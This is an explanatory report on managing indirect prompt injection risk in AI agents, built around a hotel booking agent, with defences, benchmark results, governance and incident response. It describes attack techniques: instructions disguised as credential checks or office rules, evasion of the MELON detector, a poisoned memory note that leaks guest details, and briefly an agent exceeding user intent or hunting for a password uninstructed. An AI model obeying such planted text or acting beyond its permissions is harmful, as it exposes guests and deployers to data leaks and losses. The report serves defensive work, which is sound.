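The broadest search so far, which Google reported in April, looked for known injection patterns on public web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026), a talk at a security conference in September, also studied web pages and examined the prevalence, techniques and aims of the injections on them. Researchers and platforms like these have less to gain from alarming people than companies that sell protection.

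Counting web pages that contain planted instructions doesn't give the number of attacks. An instruction on a page that no agent opens harms nobody, while one on a popular documentation site might reach thousands of agents in a day. Web crawls also miss attacks that arrive through private channels, such as EchoLeak, which uses e-mail.

Security companies have found particular malicious sites, such as the fake documentation page that Zscaler reported, which prove that some criminals are attempting these attacks. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, adds that criminals are developing tools for them, which suggests that attempts will become easier and more common. Neither the sites nor the tools establish how common attempts are now. The incident data that OWASP compared with its 2026 ranking also showed that records of actual harm remain scarce.

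A risk manager would most like to know how many malicious instructions deployed agents encounter per million tasks, and what share of them succeed. The companies that run the agents are in the best position to count both, but they don't appear to have published such figures. The contests can't supply these figures, because their participants attacked by invitation and for prizes.

A company can try to count attacks in its own traffic, but rare events are hard to count accurately. The company described earlier has an assistant with access to 20,000 outside texts a day. If its detector wrongly flags one harmless text in a thousand, it produces 20 false alarms a day, or 140 a week. If one real attack also arrives each week and the detector catches it, 140 of the 141 alarms are false, and a manager who reported every alarm as an attack would overstate the number of attacks by a factor of 141.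 Someone therefore has to read the flagged messages. A count of zero may mean only that the detector missed the attacks that arrived.

For now, attack frequency belongs among the unmeasured risks that an organisation documents under Measure 1.1, with a range of assumptions instead of a single figure. The hotel might assume anywhere from one serious attempt a year to one a week, and check whether its decision about the booking agent would change within that range.

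## Which controls reduce the risk, and by how much?

The hotel now knows that guests' messages can reach an agent that can cancel bookings, and it has some idea of how often a planted instruction works. It has to choose among the four options under Manage: avoid, reduce, transfer or accept the risk.

Most organisations will combine these approaches. Transfer is the least useful here, because it leaves the attack as likely as before, and an insurer can pay for cancelled bookings but can't make a leaked guest list private again. Avoidance eliminates the risk but gives up the benefit, so it suits the few actions whose worst outcome the hotel couldn't bear. For everything else, the decision depends on how well the controls work.

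### Training, marking and filtering

Many controls try to stop the model from obeying a planted instruction, and most performed very well in the papers that introduced them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly revised a text based on how the defence responded. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online contest. Attack success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences.

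Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in outside content by generating prompts with planted instructions and rewarding the model for sticking to the user's request. This adds no delay when the model runs, though Vassilev and colleagues warn that making an AI system more robust can make it less accurate. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, while the adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues attribute this gap to training on a fixed set of attacks, which teaches a model to resist little beyond those attacks.

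Developers have since released models that resist injection far better, as the 2026 results for Claude showed. But Dziemian and colleagues found attacks that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several model families, so the weakness doesn't seem to come from any one company's training. They call for defences in the system around the model as well.

Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both add only a few tokens. They reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks to as little as 1%, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Repeating the request doesn't help much when the attack is presented as part of the task. One successful attack on sandwiching described the attacker's steps as a credential check that the agent had to complete before it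 could do the user's task.

Filters screen content before the model reads it or screen the model's output. Most are small models trained on examples of attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters. Three, including Google's Model Armor, let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. One successful attack described a new company policy that required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a "temporary tracking file". Many real office rules are just as odd, so a filter strict enough to catch this attack would also block many harmless messages.

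A more elaborate filter, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, the outside text is probably causing them. The second run requires extra computing, and attackers still succeeded 76% of the time. The rate rose to 95% when attackers knew how MELON worked, because they could add an instruction to ignore the malicious part if the task was only to summarise.

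These figures are worse than the hotel should expect from an ordinary attacker. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and the automated attack on the filters could see each filter's confidence score. Someone who sends one message to a hotel has no such feedback. Filters stop crude attacks, and Nasr and colleagues consider them useful for that. But an attacker can often buy the same product and practise on it, so a filter that blocks most standard attacks still offers little protection against anyone willing to practise for a few days. David C advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who understand how their product reduces it.

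### Limiting what the agent can do

Permissions work differently because ordinary software enforces them, whatever the model writes. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever sent the text it is processing. While reading a guest's message, the hotel's agent could then do only what that guest could do on the hotel's website. A malicious message could cancel the sender's own booking, which the sender could have done anyway.

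An agent's tools often allow more than its task needs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "find", a standard command that locates files but can also run code on them. The paper suggests giving the agent a tool that can only search.

The main drawback of sandboxing is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox for its coding agent as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. Employees who find the limits annoying may switch them off.

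Limits on outgoing traffic can miss data sent through channels the agent needs for its work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits e-mail, a hijacked agent can put sensitive data in a plausible e-mail. The hotel could restrict the agent to replying to the guest who wrote, but that guest might be the attacker, so the hotel would also have to keep other guests' records out of the agent's reach while it writes the reply.

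Writing permissions by hand for every task would take too long in a large company. Progent, a research system, uses a language model to write rules about which tools an agent may call and with what inputs, and ordinary software then checks each call against them. The Progent paper reports that this cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Those were standard attacks, so the result may be unreliable for the same reason as the scores that Nasr and colleagues overturned.

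In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and averaged three runs. Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote to get around it did no better, at 2.6%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they tried only one adaptive template on a weak model, whereas Nasr and colleagues used several methods and hundreds of people.

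Checking permissions takes little time. *Kairos* (2026) describes another system that checks an agent's requests before they take effect. Its proxy added an average of 1.15 milliseconds per request across 50 permitted requests, much less than the model takes to respond.

### Keeping outside text from choosing the actions

An agent with sensible permissions can still misuse them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore propose that once an agent has read untrusted content, it should be impossible for that content to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that come close to this in different ways:

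| Design pattern | How it works | What a planted instruction can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it arrives in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside content | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
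| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside content and has no tools | Corrupt the values that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program for the task before any outside content arrives | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes text, such as the user's request, once the model no longer needs it | Influence the steps before the removal |

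All six designs make the agent less flexible. An action selector could give a hotel guest the check-in time or a link to the cancellation page, but it couldn't tell them whether the room would suit a nervous dog. A coding agent would be safest if a quarantined model reduced outside documentation to a strict list of functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters, but the agent would then lack the explanations and examples that programmers usually rely on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this loss of flexibility. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models, but that agents built for particular jobs can.

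### A request inside CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, is the best-known implementation of the code-then-execute pattern. Suppose a hotel employee asks the agent to send Ms Okafor her invoice, using the address in her latest message. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

1. A privileged model reads the employee's request, but not the guest's message, and writes a short program. The program fetches the message, extracts the address, fetches the invoice and sends it.
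2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. For the extraction, it passes the message to a quarantined model that has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The privileged model never sees the message or the address.
4. Before the e-mail goes out, the interpreter checks the labels against the hotel's policy, which might allow invoices to go only to the address on the booking.

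If the message also contains an order to cancel every booking in August, the order has no effect, because the program has no step for cancelling bookings. If the message came from someone pretending to be Ms Okafor, the program would do exactly what the employee asked and send the invoice to the impostor's address, so only the policy check in step 4 can stop it. The same check would refuse the real Ms Okafor if she had changed her address.

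In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) examined these two layers of protection separately in AgentDojo's banking environment. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the program for the user's task would never use. Separating the two models should defeat most of those attacks without any policy. In the other 47, protection depends on the policy checks. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL, some attacks succeeded with the checks off and none succeeded with them on.

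### What CaMeL costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that in CaMeL's own evaluation, it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. That much security would be well worth a loss of seven percentage points in task completion.

Other researchers have since got much less work out of it. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares three systems on the same AgentDojo cases, using adapted versions of the code that CaMeL's and Progent's developers released:

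| System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 31.0% | 29.9% |
| Progent | 24 of 629 | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| SecureClaw | 4 of 629 | 56.6% | 60.8% |

*AgentSys* (2026) also reports that CaMeL completes about 30% of tasks when there is no attack. In the tests by Garby and colleagues, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs of the banking tasks with its policy checks on, about half as many as with them off. Strict policies may therefore explain much of the gap, although the models and the software that connected CaMeL to the benchmark also differed. All three sets of low scores come from people presenting a rival system, who had little reason to spend much time tuning CaMeL. A company considering CaMeL should test it on the company's own tasks, with the policy it intends to enforce.

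CaMeL also needs more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for a typical task. If the hotel's agent costs $1,000 a month to run, CaMeL would bring that to about $2,800. A filter that cleans outside content before the agent reads it used 2.67 times the output tokens but about half the input tokens.

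### What still gets through

Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking of private data. CaMeL labels a variable as secret if a secret causes the program to change it, but not if a secret causes the program to leave it unchanged, even though the unchanged value also reveals information about the secret. The second leak is in the software around the interpreter, which retries when the policy blocks a program. Whether each attempt is blocked can reveal one yes-or-no fact about the secret, and enough attempts can reveal all of it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, adds that outside data can still influence which of its existing branches a program takes.

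Engineers can fix errors like the first two. Garby and colleagues built a system in which every value carries a label that no program step can accidentally drop, and used the proof-checking language Lean to verify that it works. In the banking tests, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs.

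In both failures, the user asked the agent to read a file and pay as it instructed, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. The agent carried out the user's request using data that the user was wrong to trust. Garby and colleagues regard this as a limit of the whole approach, and note that CaMeL's developers reported the same case. An isolation system can establish that the payment details came from an outsider, but not whether the bill is genuine. Banks and hotels faced this problem long before they used agents, and the usual remedies, such as phoning the supplier about new bank details, still work.

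The labels also depend on people assigning them correctly. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into a request, the system will treat it as the employee's own words.

### Asking a person to approve

A person can recognise a strange payment, but human approval doesn't reliably catch the remaining cases because people stop checking the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment.

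A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated check that replaces most of the requests. The check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. People caught only six that it would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

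The automated check is a second model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the outside content or the agent's explanations. An attacker who hijacks the agent therefore can't send instructions directly to the checker. If a file contains instructions to send passwords to a web address, the checker receives the agent's attempt to send them to an address the user never mentioned, but not the file's instructions. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the checker blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted.

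Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models with the check on. But the success rate without it averaged only 0.09% for Anthropic's latest models, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than against the check, so the result doesn't show that the check would withstand an attacker who studied it.

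People do better with fewer, larger decisions. When Claude Code presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them. The hotel could let its agent change single bookings freely and require an employee's approval only to cancel more than five at once. The employee should see a list of the bookings pulled directly from the database, because a hijacked agent could describe the cancellations as routine cleanup.

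Even an attentive person will miss some attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a hijacked coding agent that adds a line of code referring to a malicious package without downloading it. The programmer later sees an error about the missing package and installs it.

### Can anyone remove the flaw?

A language model has no built-in boundary between commands and data. Security engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy vulnerability, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that organisations can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks.

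Attackers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software.

This argument is about the model, so a system could still stay safe when its model is confused. In June 2026, NIST announced a result that sounds broader. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of mathematical rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev concludes that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them.

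The proof assumes that prompts can be of any length and that everything an AI system does is computation. It also assumes that a policy forbids infinitely many prompts, which is reasonable, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words. A "checker" is a program that accepts a statement only if it receives a valid proof of it. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Choose a large number *n*, and let *T* be the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits".
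2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. *T* must therefore be true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Now write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of *T* for some *x*, and then outputs that *x*.
4. This program needs about log₂ *n* bits to store the number *n*, plus a fixed amount for everything else. For large *n*, its total length is less than *n* bits.
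5. If the program ever produced an *x*, a short program would have output a prompt that only long programs can output. That is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts a proof of *T*, even though *T* is often true.

The argument shows that a checker can't prove certain facts about a prompt's complexity, but it doesn't show that a harmful prompt will get through. A filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and every *x* in the proof comes from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks. A policy that blocked every prompt would be secure but useless, so a theorem about all policies can't be right unless it requires the system to do some useful work.

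Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length, and it relies on the same statement *T*. Vassilev also makes a stronger, practical point that a modern model's prompt can hold too many different texts for anyone to test them all. This point and the results of Nasr and colleagues give good reason to expect attackers to keep finding ways past filters, whether or not the theorem proves it.

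Vassilev counts programs that restrict an agent's tools and approval steps as guardrails, so the conclusion is meant to cover them, but the paper doesn't discuss isolation designs such as CaMeL. The argument largely doesn't apply to these designs, because Vassilev's examples all exploit the ambiguity of language. That ambiguity matters when a guardrail has to judge what a text means, which a permission check doesn't have to do. If the hotel's agent has no access to the payment system, no wording in a guest's message can make it pay anyone, as long as the permission system itself has no flaw.

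Garby and colleagues proved something close to this for their system. Unless a program explicitly marks outside data as trusted, even a completely hijacked model can do only what the policy on its tools allows. The guarantee depends on people labelling the sources correctly and putting checks on every sensitive tool. It also doesn't cover false information, such as the fake bill, or bad choices among the actions the policy permits.

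### Accepting what remains

NIST sensibly concludes from Vassilev's work that organisations should keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make an attack take more resources than it is worth to the attacker. An organisation therefore has to keep reviewing the residual risk it accepted at launch.

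Multiplying the failure rates of separate controls can understate the remaining risk. Suppose a filter misses 10% of attacks and the model, tested without the filter, obeys 5%. With both in place, the expected attack success rate is 0.5% only if the failures are independent. Nasr and colleagues got past several guardrails at once, and an attacker who words an instruction as an ordinary office rule may well fool the filter and the model for the same reason.

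The hotel can allow for this by asking what it would lose if every control that depends on a model's judgement failed. It has assumed between one serious attempt a year and one a week, and a successful attack could destroy a day's bookings, worth $30,000. Suppose its tests show a 5% success rate. Limiting the agent to the booking of the guest who wrote the message reduces the loss per attack to $150:

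| Expected loss per year, with one attempt a week | 5% of attacks succeed | All attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can cancel any booking | $78,000 | $1,560,000 |
| The agent can cancel only the sender's booking | $390 | $7,800 |

In practice, the hotel would switch the agent off long before it lost $1.5 million. But the permission limit keeps the loss affordable even if the hotel's estimate of the attack success rate is wrong by a factor of 20. Without the limit, the hotel's decision depends almost entirely on a test score, and a better attacker could succeed more often than the test indicated.

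A low attack success rate is a reasonable basis for accepting small or reversible losses, such as a clumsy reply to a guest. For severe and irreversible losses, the organisation needs a limit that holds even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. Without one, it should not give the agent that task. The organisation should record which attacks it tested, how often it assumed they would occur and which permissions it relied on when it accepted the risk. If any of these changes, for example when the agent gets a new tool, the organisation has to decide again.

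## Who is responsible, and what happens after a successful attack?

The hotel has accepted some residual risk from its booking agent, so it should expect an attack to succeed eventually. When that happens, it will need someone with the authority to stop the agent, and records that an investigator can use to work out the cause. Both are hard to arrange during an emergency, especially when other companies control many parts of the system.

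Suppose the hotel bought the agent from a software company, which built it on another company's language model. A third company supplies the connector that fetches guests' messages from a booking website. The agent saves notes about guests' preferences, and the hotel recently allowed it to email confirmations.

An attacker poses as a guest and sends a message with a planted instruction to save a note with orders to copy every group confirmation to an outside address. A receptionist asks the agent to answer the morning's messages, and the agent saves the note. Three weeks later, another receptionist asks it to confirm a wedding party of 40. The agent loads the note and sends the attacker 40 names and phone numbers.

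### Five parties to one attack

Five parties could have prevented this leak or made it less likely:

| Party | What it could have done | What it may not have known |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model to resist planted instructions | That a hotel would connect the model to strangers' messages |
| Agent builder | Stopped guests' text from creating permanent notes | Which recipients the hotel trusts |
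| Tool provider (the connector) | Marked each message as outside content | That an agent would read the messages |
| Deployer (the hotel) | Limited confirmations to the address on the booking | How the agent creates and selects its notes |
| User (the receptionist) | Noticed the extra recipient | That the note existed |

All five can do sensible work and still leave a gap. For example, the agent builder may have written a rule that stops outside text from creating notes, but the rule relies on a marker that the connector doesn't add. The connector's supplier never promised a marker, and the hotel read about the rule in the product documentation and assumed it worked. Testing either product alone might not reveal the problem. To find it, the hotel would have to send a hostile test message through the booking website and follow it to the agent's memory.

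The companies also know little about each other's parts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It cites a finding that model developers don't know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and tells them. Workshop participants said they couldn't see what suppliers of outside applications would do with their data. The report collects experts' concerns and doesn't measure how common each problem is.

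Participants in a roundtable about serious AI incidents left open who is responsible for fixing the damage after an incident. The Future Society (2026), the non-profit that reported on the roundtable, also describes accountability as "fragmented across the value chain". NIST's report on its May 2026 incident workshop, IR 8621, likewise leaves the question of responsibilities to future work.

For now, it makes sense for the deployer to be responsible for how sources, tools and data are combined in its agent. Only the hotel knows what that combination is, and it can switch the agent off. But a hotel can't retrain a model or rewrite the memory system, so the agent builder should be responsible for defects and for safe default settings, such as leaving memory off until a customer turns it on. A hotel that builds its own agent takes on those duties too.

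The receptionist should carry the least responsibility. They could not see the note, and Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands showed that people rarely catch a bad request among many routine ones. It is reasonable to ask receptionists to report anything odd, as long as they know whom to tell.

### What to settle beforehand

In practice, much of the Govern function consists of a few decisions the hotel should make before the agent starts work. One is who may connect a new content source, since each connection makes the map out of date. The hotel could name one person to approve connections and have the software block any that person hasn't approved. This won't cover employees who use AI services through personal accounts, which participants in NIST's monitoring workshops described as an obstacle.

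The hotel also has to decide who can accept residual risk. That person should control the budget that would cover the loss, and preferably shouldn't be the manager whose project depends on the launch. If the agent can cancel only the sender's booking, the hotel could lose $7,800 a year if every attack succeeded, and the front office manager might be allowed to accept that risk. Without that limit, the hotel could lose $1.56 million, and the owners should decide whether to accept the risk. The hotel should assign the decision based on the loss if every attack succeeded, because otherwise a misleadingly good test score could leave it to someone more junior.

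Participants in NIST's workshop on the Cyber AI Profile described multidisciplinary governance bodies and new roles such as chief AI officer. A committee is useful for gathering the facts, but unless a specific person signs the decision, nobody may feel obliged to revisit it.

Suppliers should disclose at least:

- the model version, with notice before it changes
- the results of injection tests, including how many attempts the attackers made and whether they could adapt
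- which events the supplier logs, how long it keeps them and how quickly a customer can get them
- how soon it will report an incident, and whom to call at night

Access to logs is likely to cause the most trouble. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and privacy promises to business customers can also block sharing. The hotel should find out whether these limits apply while it is negotiating the contract.

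A questionnaire from SANS, a security training organisation, asks whether a company's plan for an incident at a supplier covers whom to call, what to request and what obligations the company has to its customers. It also asks whether the company could switch to computing capacity it controls if its model provider refused to process its material during an incident. Such a refusal could easily happen if investigators submit malicious text for a model to analyse and the provider's safeguards block it.

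### When to assess the system again

Rao and colleagues list the criteria for a new evaluation as another open question. A workable set of triggers for the hotel might be:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new content source, or new people who can write to an existing one | The map of every route that starts there |
| A new tool or a wider permission | The map and the estimate of losses |
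| A new model version | The attack tests |
| A changed tool description | A comparison with the approved text, then the tests if the meaning differs |
| Memory switched on or shared with another agent | The map and the tests |
| A successful attack or a near miss | The assumptions behind the accepted risk |

In the example, adding permission to send e-mail should have triggered a new assessment. The poisoned note could do little harm before that change, but afterwards it could leak guests' details, even though the model, the memory and the note were the same.

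Workshop participants found it hard to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases, and a hotel can't commission a red team every month. The hotel could instead run 200 stored attacks automatically after each update. If 5% normally succeed, it would expect about ten successes and could investigate when there are 17 or more, which would happen by chance after only about one update in 40. A normal result wouldn't show that the new model resists new attacks, so the hotel should also have people attack the agent at fixed intervals, even if nothing in the system has changed.

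### Noticing the attack and tracing its source

Content filters raise many false alarms, so the hotel should also monitor what the agent does. An alert should trigger when the agent sends a confirmation to an address that isn't on the booking, or saves a note right after reading a stranger's message. The hotel should monitor blocked actions too. If the mail tool refuses an unknown recipient, no data has leaked, but the attack may already have got past the model, and the next one may use a permitted route.

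Someone also needs to be responsible for each alert. One participant in NIST's workshops said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly. The hotel could list a responsible person and a first step for each type of alert.

To trace the leak, an investigator works backwards from the e-mail to the task, from the task to the prompt, from the prompt to the note, and from the note to the attacker's message. This works only if the logs contain:

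- the request and the user who made it
- every text that entered the prompt, with its source and the time
- the model version and settings
- every tool call, with its inputs, its result and any permission decision
- every note the agent saved or changed, with a link to the texts in the prompt at that moment

Without the last item, the trail ends at a note that the agent apparently wrote by itself. The logs should hold copies of outside texts as well as links, because an attacker can change a web page after the attack. The hotel also has to keep the logs long enough. If it deletes them after 14 days, the attacker's message will be gone a week before the leak.

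A complete log shows which texts were in the prompt, but not which one caused the action. The investigator can test whether the note was the cause by replaying the task with and without it, in a sandbox with the e-mail tool disconnected. Because a model can respond differently to the same prompt, one replay of each version isn't enough. If the agent adds the outside address in 18 of 20 runs with the note and in none of 20 without it, the note is almost certainly the cause. The test may be impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the old model version.

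The attacker's instruction is also in the logs. An investigator who asks an AI assistant to summarise the logs exposes another system to the instruction, so that assistant should have no tools and no access to private data beyond the logs.

In the hotel's case, the records are spread over several companies. Rao and colleagues identify fragmented logging as a barrier, and cite research showing that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent in a large system at once. Timestamps from different machines may therefore put events in the wrong order. It helps if every company records the same task number and links each step to the one before it.

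Detailed logs are also a privacy risk, since full prompts contain guests' names, requests and perhaps health needs. The hotel could keep the full text for 90 days and let only two people read it. After that, it could keep only a fingerprint of each text, which wouldn't preserve what guests wrote but would still show whether a known malicious message had reached the agent.

Logging has to be in place before an attack. An abstract that NIST (2026) published for its incident workshop recommends that responders arrange in advance for prompts to be logged and add retrieval stores and agents' tool chains to their inventory.

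### Stopping the agent

A hijacked agent may not stop when told to, because the order is just more text in its prompt. The hotel should use the surrounding software to suspend the agent, its scheduled tasks and any other agents it has started. It should then revoke the agent's access in the mail system, the booking database and every other connected service. Access that the agent has passed on may still work after the suspension. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to list each system's accounts, keys and delegation tokens before an incident. Without such a list, the hotel may revoke the main account and miss a key that still works.

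Saul also recommends preparing a decision tree that covers what a company can isolate without breaking its operations, and the consequences of doing nothing. The hotel's tree might start with removing the agent's permission to send e-mail, while receptionists write the confirmations themselves. If the agent is also changing bookings, they would suspend it completely. Any receptionist on duty should be able to suspend the agent, but only a named manager should be able to restart it.

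A rough calculation shows how readily they should use that power. Suppose suspending the agent for an hour costs $60 in extra work, and an unstopped attack costs $30,000. If the suspension would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of a real attack is above $60 ÷ $30,000, or 0.2%. If the agent's permissions already limit the loss to $150, the chance must be above 40%, so a well-restricted agent needs fewer emergency stops.

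Before anyone cleans up, the hotel should save a copy of the logs, the memory and the current settings. Deleting the malicious message first might destroy the only evidence of how the attack worked.

### Cleaning poisoned memory

Deleting the attacker's note may not remove the false rule, because the agent could have copied it into a summary, a support ticket or another agent's memory during the three weeks before the leak. The hotel has to search all of these, along with the document store and its search index.

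If every note has a record of its sources, staff can find the notes derived from the attacker's message and delete only those. Without these records, the safer option is to restore the memory from a copy made before the message arrived, even though this loses three weeks of guests' preferences. Restoring last night's backup would bring the malicious note back. The agent shouldn't do the cleaning, because it would have to read the note and might follow its instructions again.

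The SANS questionnaire asks whether a company could prove that nobody tampered with its files, or could only say that it found no evidence of tampering. The hotel could get closer to proof by storing regular copies of the memory where the agent can't change them. Before restarting the agent, the hotel should repeat the request that caused the leak, try several similar ones, and close the route the attacker used. Otherwise the same message could poison the memory again.

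### Whom to tell

The hotel should tell the guests whose details leaked, because the attacker may call them and pretend to be the hotel. It should also tell the agent builder, the connector's supplier and the model developer, since other customers may have the same weakness. Depending on the law and its contracts, it may also have to inform a data protection authority and its insurer. If the injection led to a payment, the hotel should call the bank first, while the bank may still be able to stop the transfer.

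The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for NIST's incident workshop. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body, while information sharing is a continuing exchange between companies, researchers and governments. The hotel may have a legal duty to report the attack, and sharing information about it helps others to recognise it.

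Information sharing still works poorly. Participants in the monitoring workshops didn't know where to report problematic behaviour by a model, as opposed to an ordinary software vulnerability, and saw few incentives to report incidents at all. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network proposed a public database of AI vulnerabilities, according to the Technology Policy Institute's (2026) summary of responses to NIST's request for information on agent security. The database would resemble the CVE list, the catalogue of software flaws that includes EchoLeak.

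A useful report includes the planted text, the model version and the sequence of tool calls, but not the guests' data. The sender should put the planted text in a clearly labelled attachment and warn the recipient, whose e-mail assistant might otherwise treat it as an instruction.

### Which official guidance covers an injected agent?

NIST's general guidance on incidents is Special Publication 800-61. Its April 2025 revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues), ties incident response to all six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework. At the May 2026 workshop, Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories of AI incident in *AI Incident Management* (2026). One, "AI under attack", includes prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft. The other covers harm from misuse or malfunction, such as a model that makes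 up facts.

Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that the existing definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute. NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident includes an event that endangers information "without lawful authority", but the hotel's agent had permission to send e-mail. The objection is stronger for an agent that causes harm without an attacker. In an injection, the outsider never had authority over the guests' data, so the definition fits reasonably well. But responders who look only for a stolen password or malicious software won't find either.

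NIST IR 8621, published on 2 November 2026, names an update of SP 800-61 as future work, along with possible resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. Until that update comes out, companies have to adapt the general guidance to agents on their own.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) is more detailed but addresses a different problem. (NSA is the US National Security Agency, and CISA is the agency responsible for protecting civilian networks and infrastructure.) The document sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the practices may also apply to deployers.

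They deal with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. According to a footnote, actions resulting from an adversarial prompt injection count as instructed, so an injection isn't treated as the primary cause of a control incident. The leak at the hotel therefore falls outside the definition.

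The distinction exists because an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information. One event can be both. If a developer's agent broke into the hotel's network during a test without being told to, the developer would have a control incident and the hotel a cybersecurity incident. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the practices for leaving victims exposed. The practices do include coordination with affected parties and a channel for outsiders' reports, but a victim would still need its own response plan.

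The distinction is also hard to apply during the first hour. The hotel can see only that its agent has sent 40 phone numbers to a stranger. It has to stop the agent right away, but it learns whether someone planted an instruction only after tracing the e-mail back to its source. Some cases are also mixed. An attacker might order an agent to export a guest list, and the agent might find the folder locked and look for a password without being told to.

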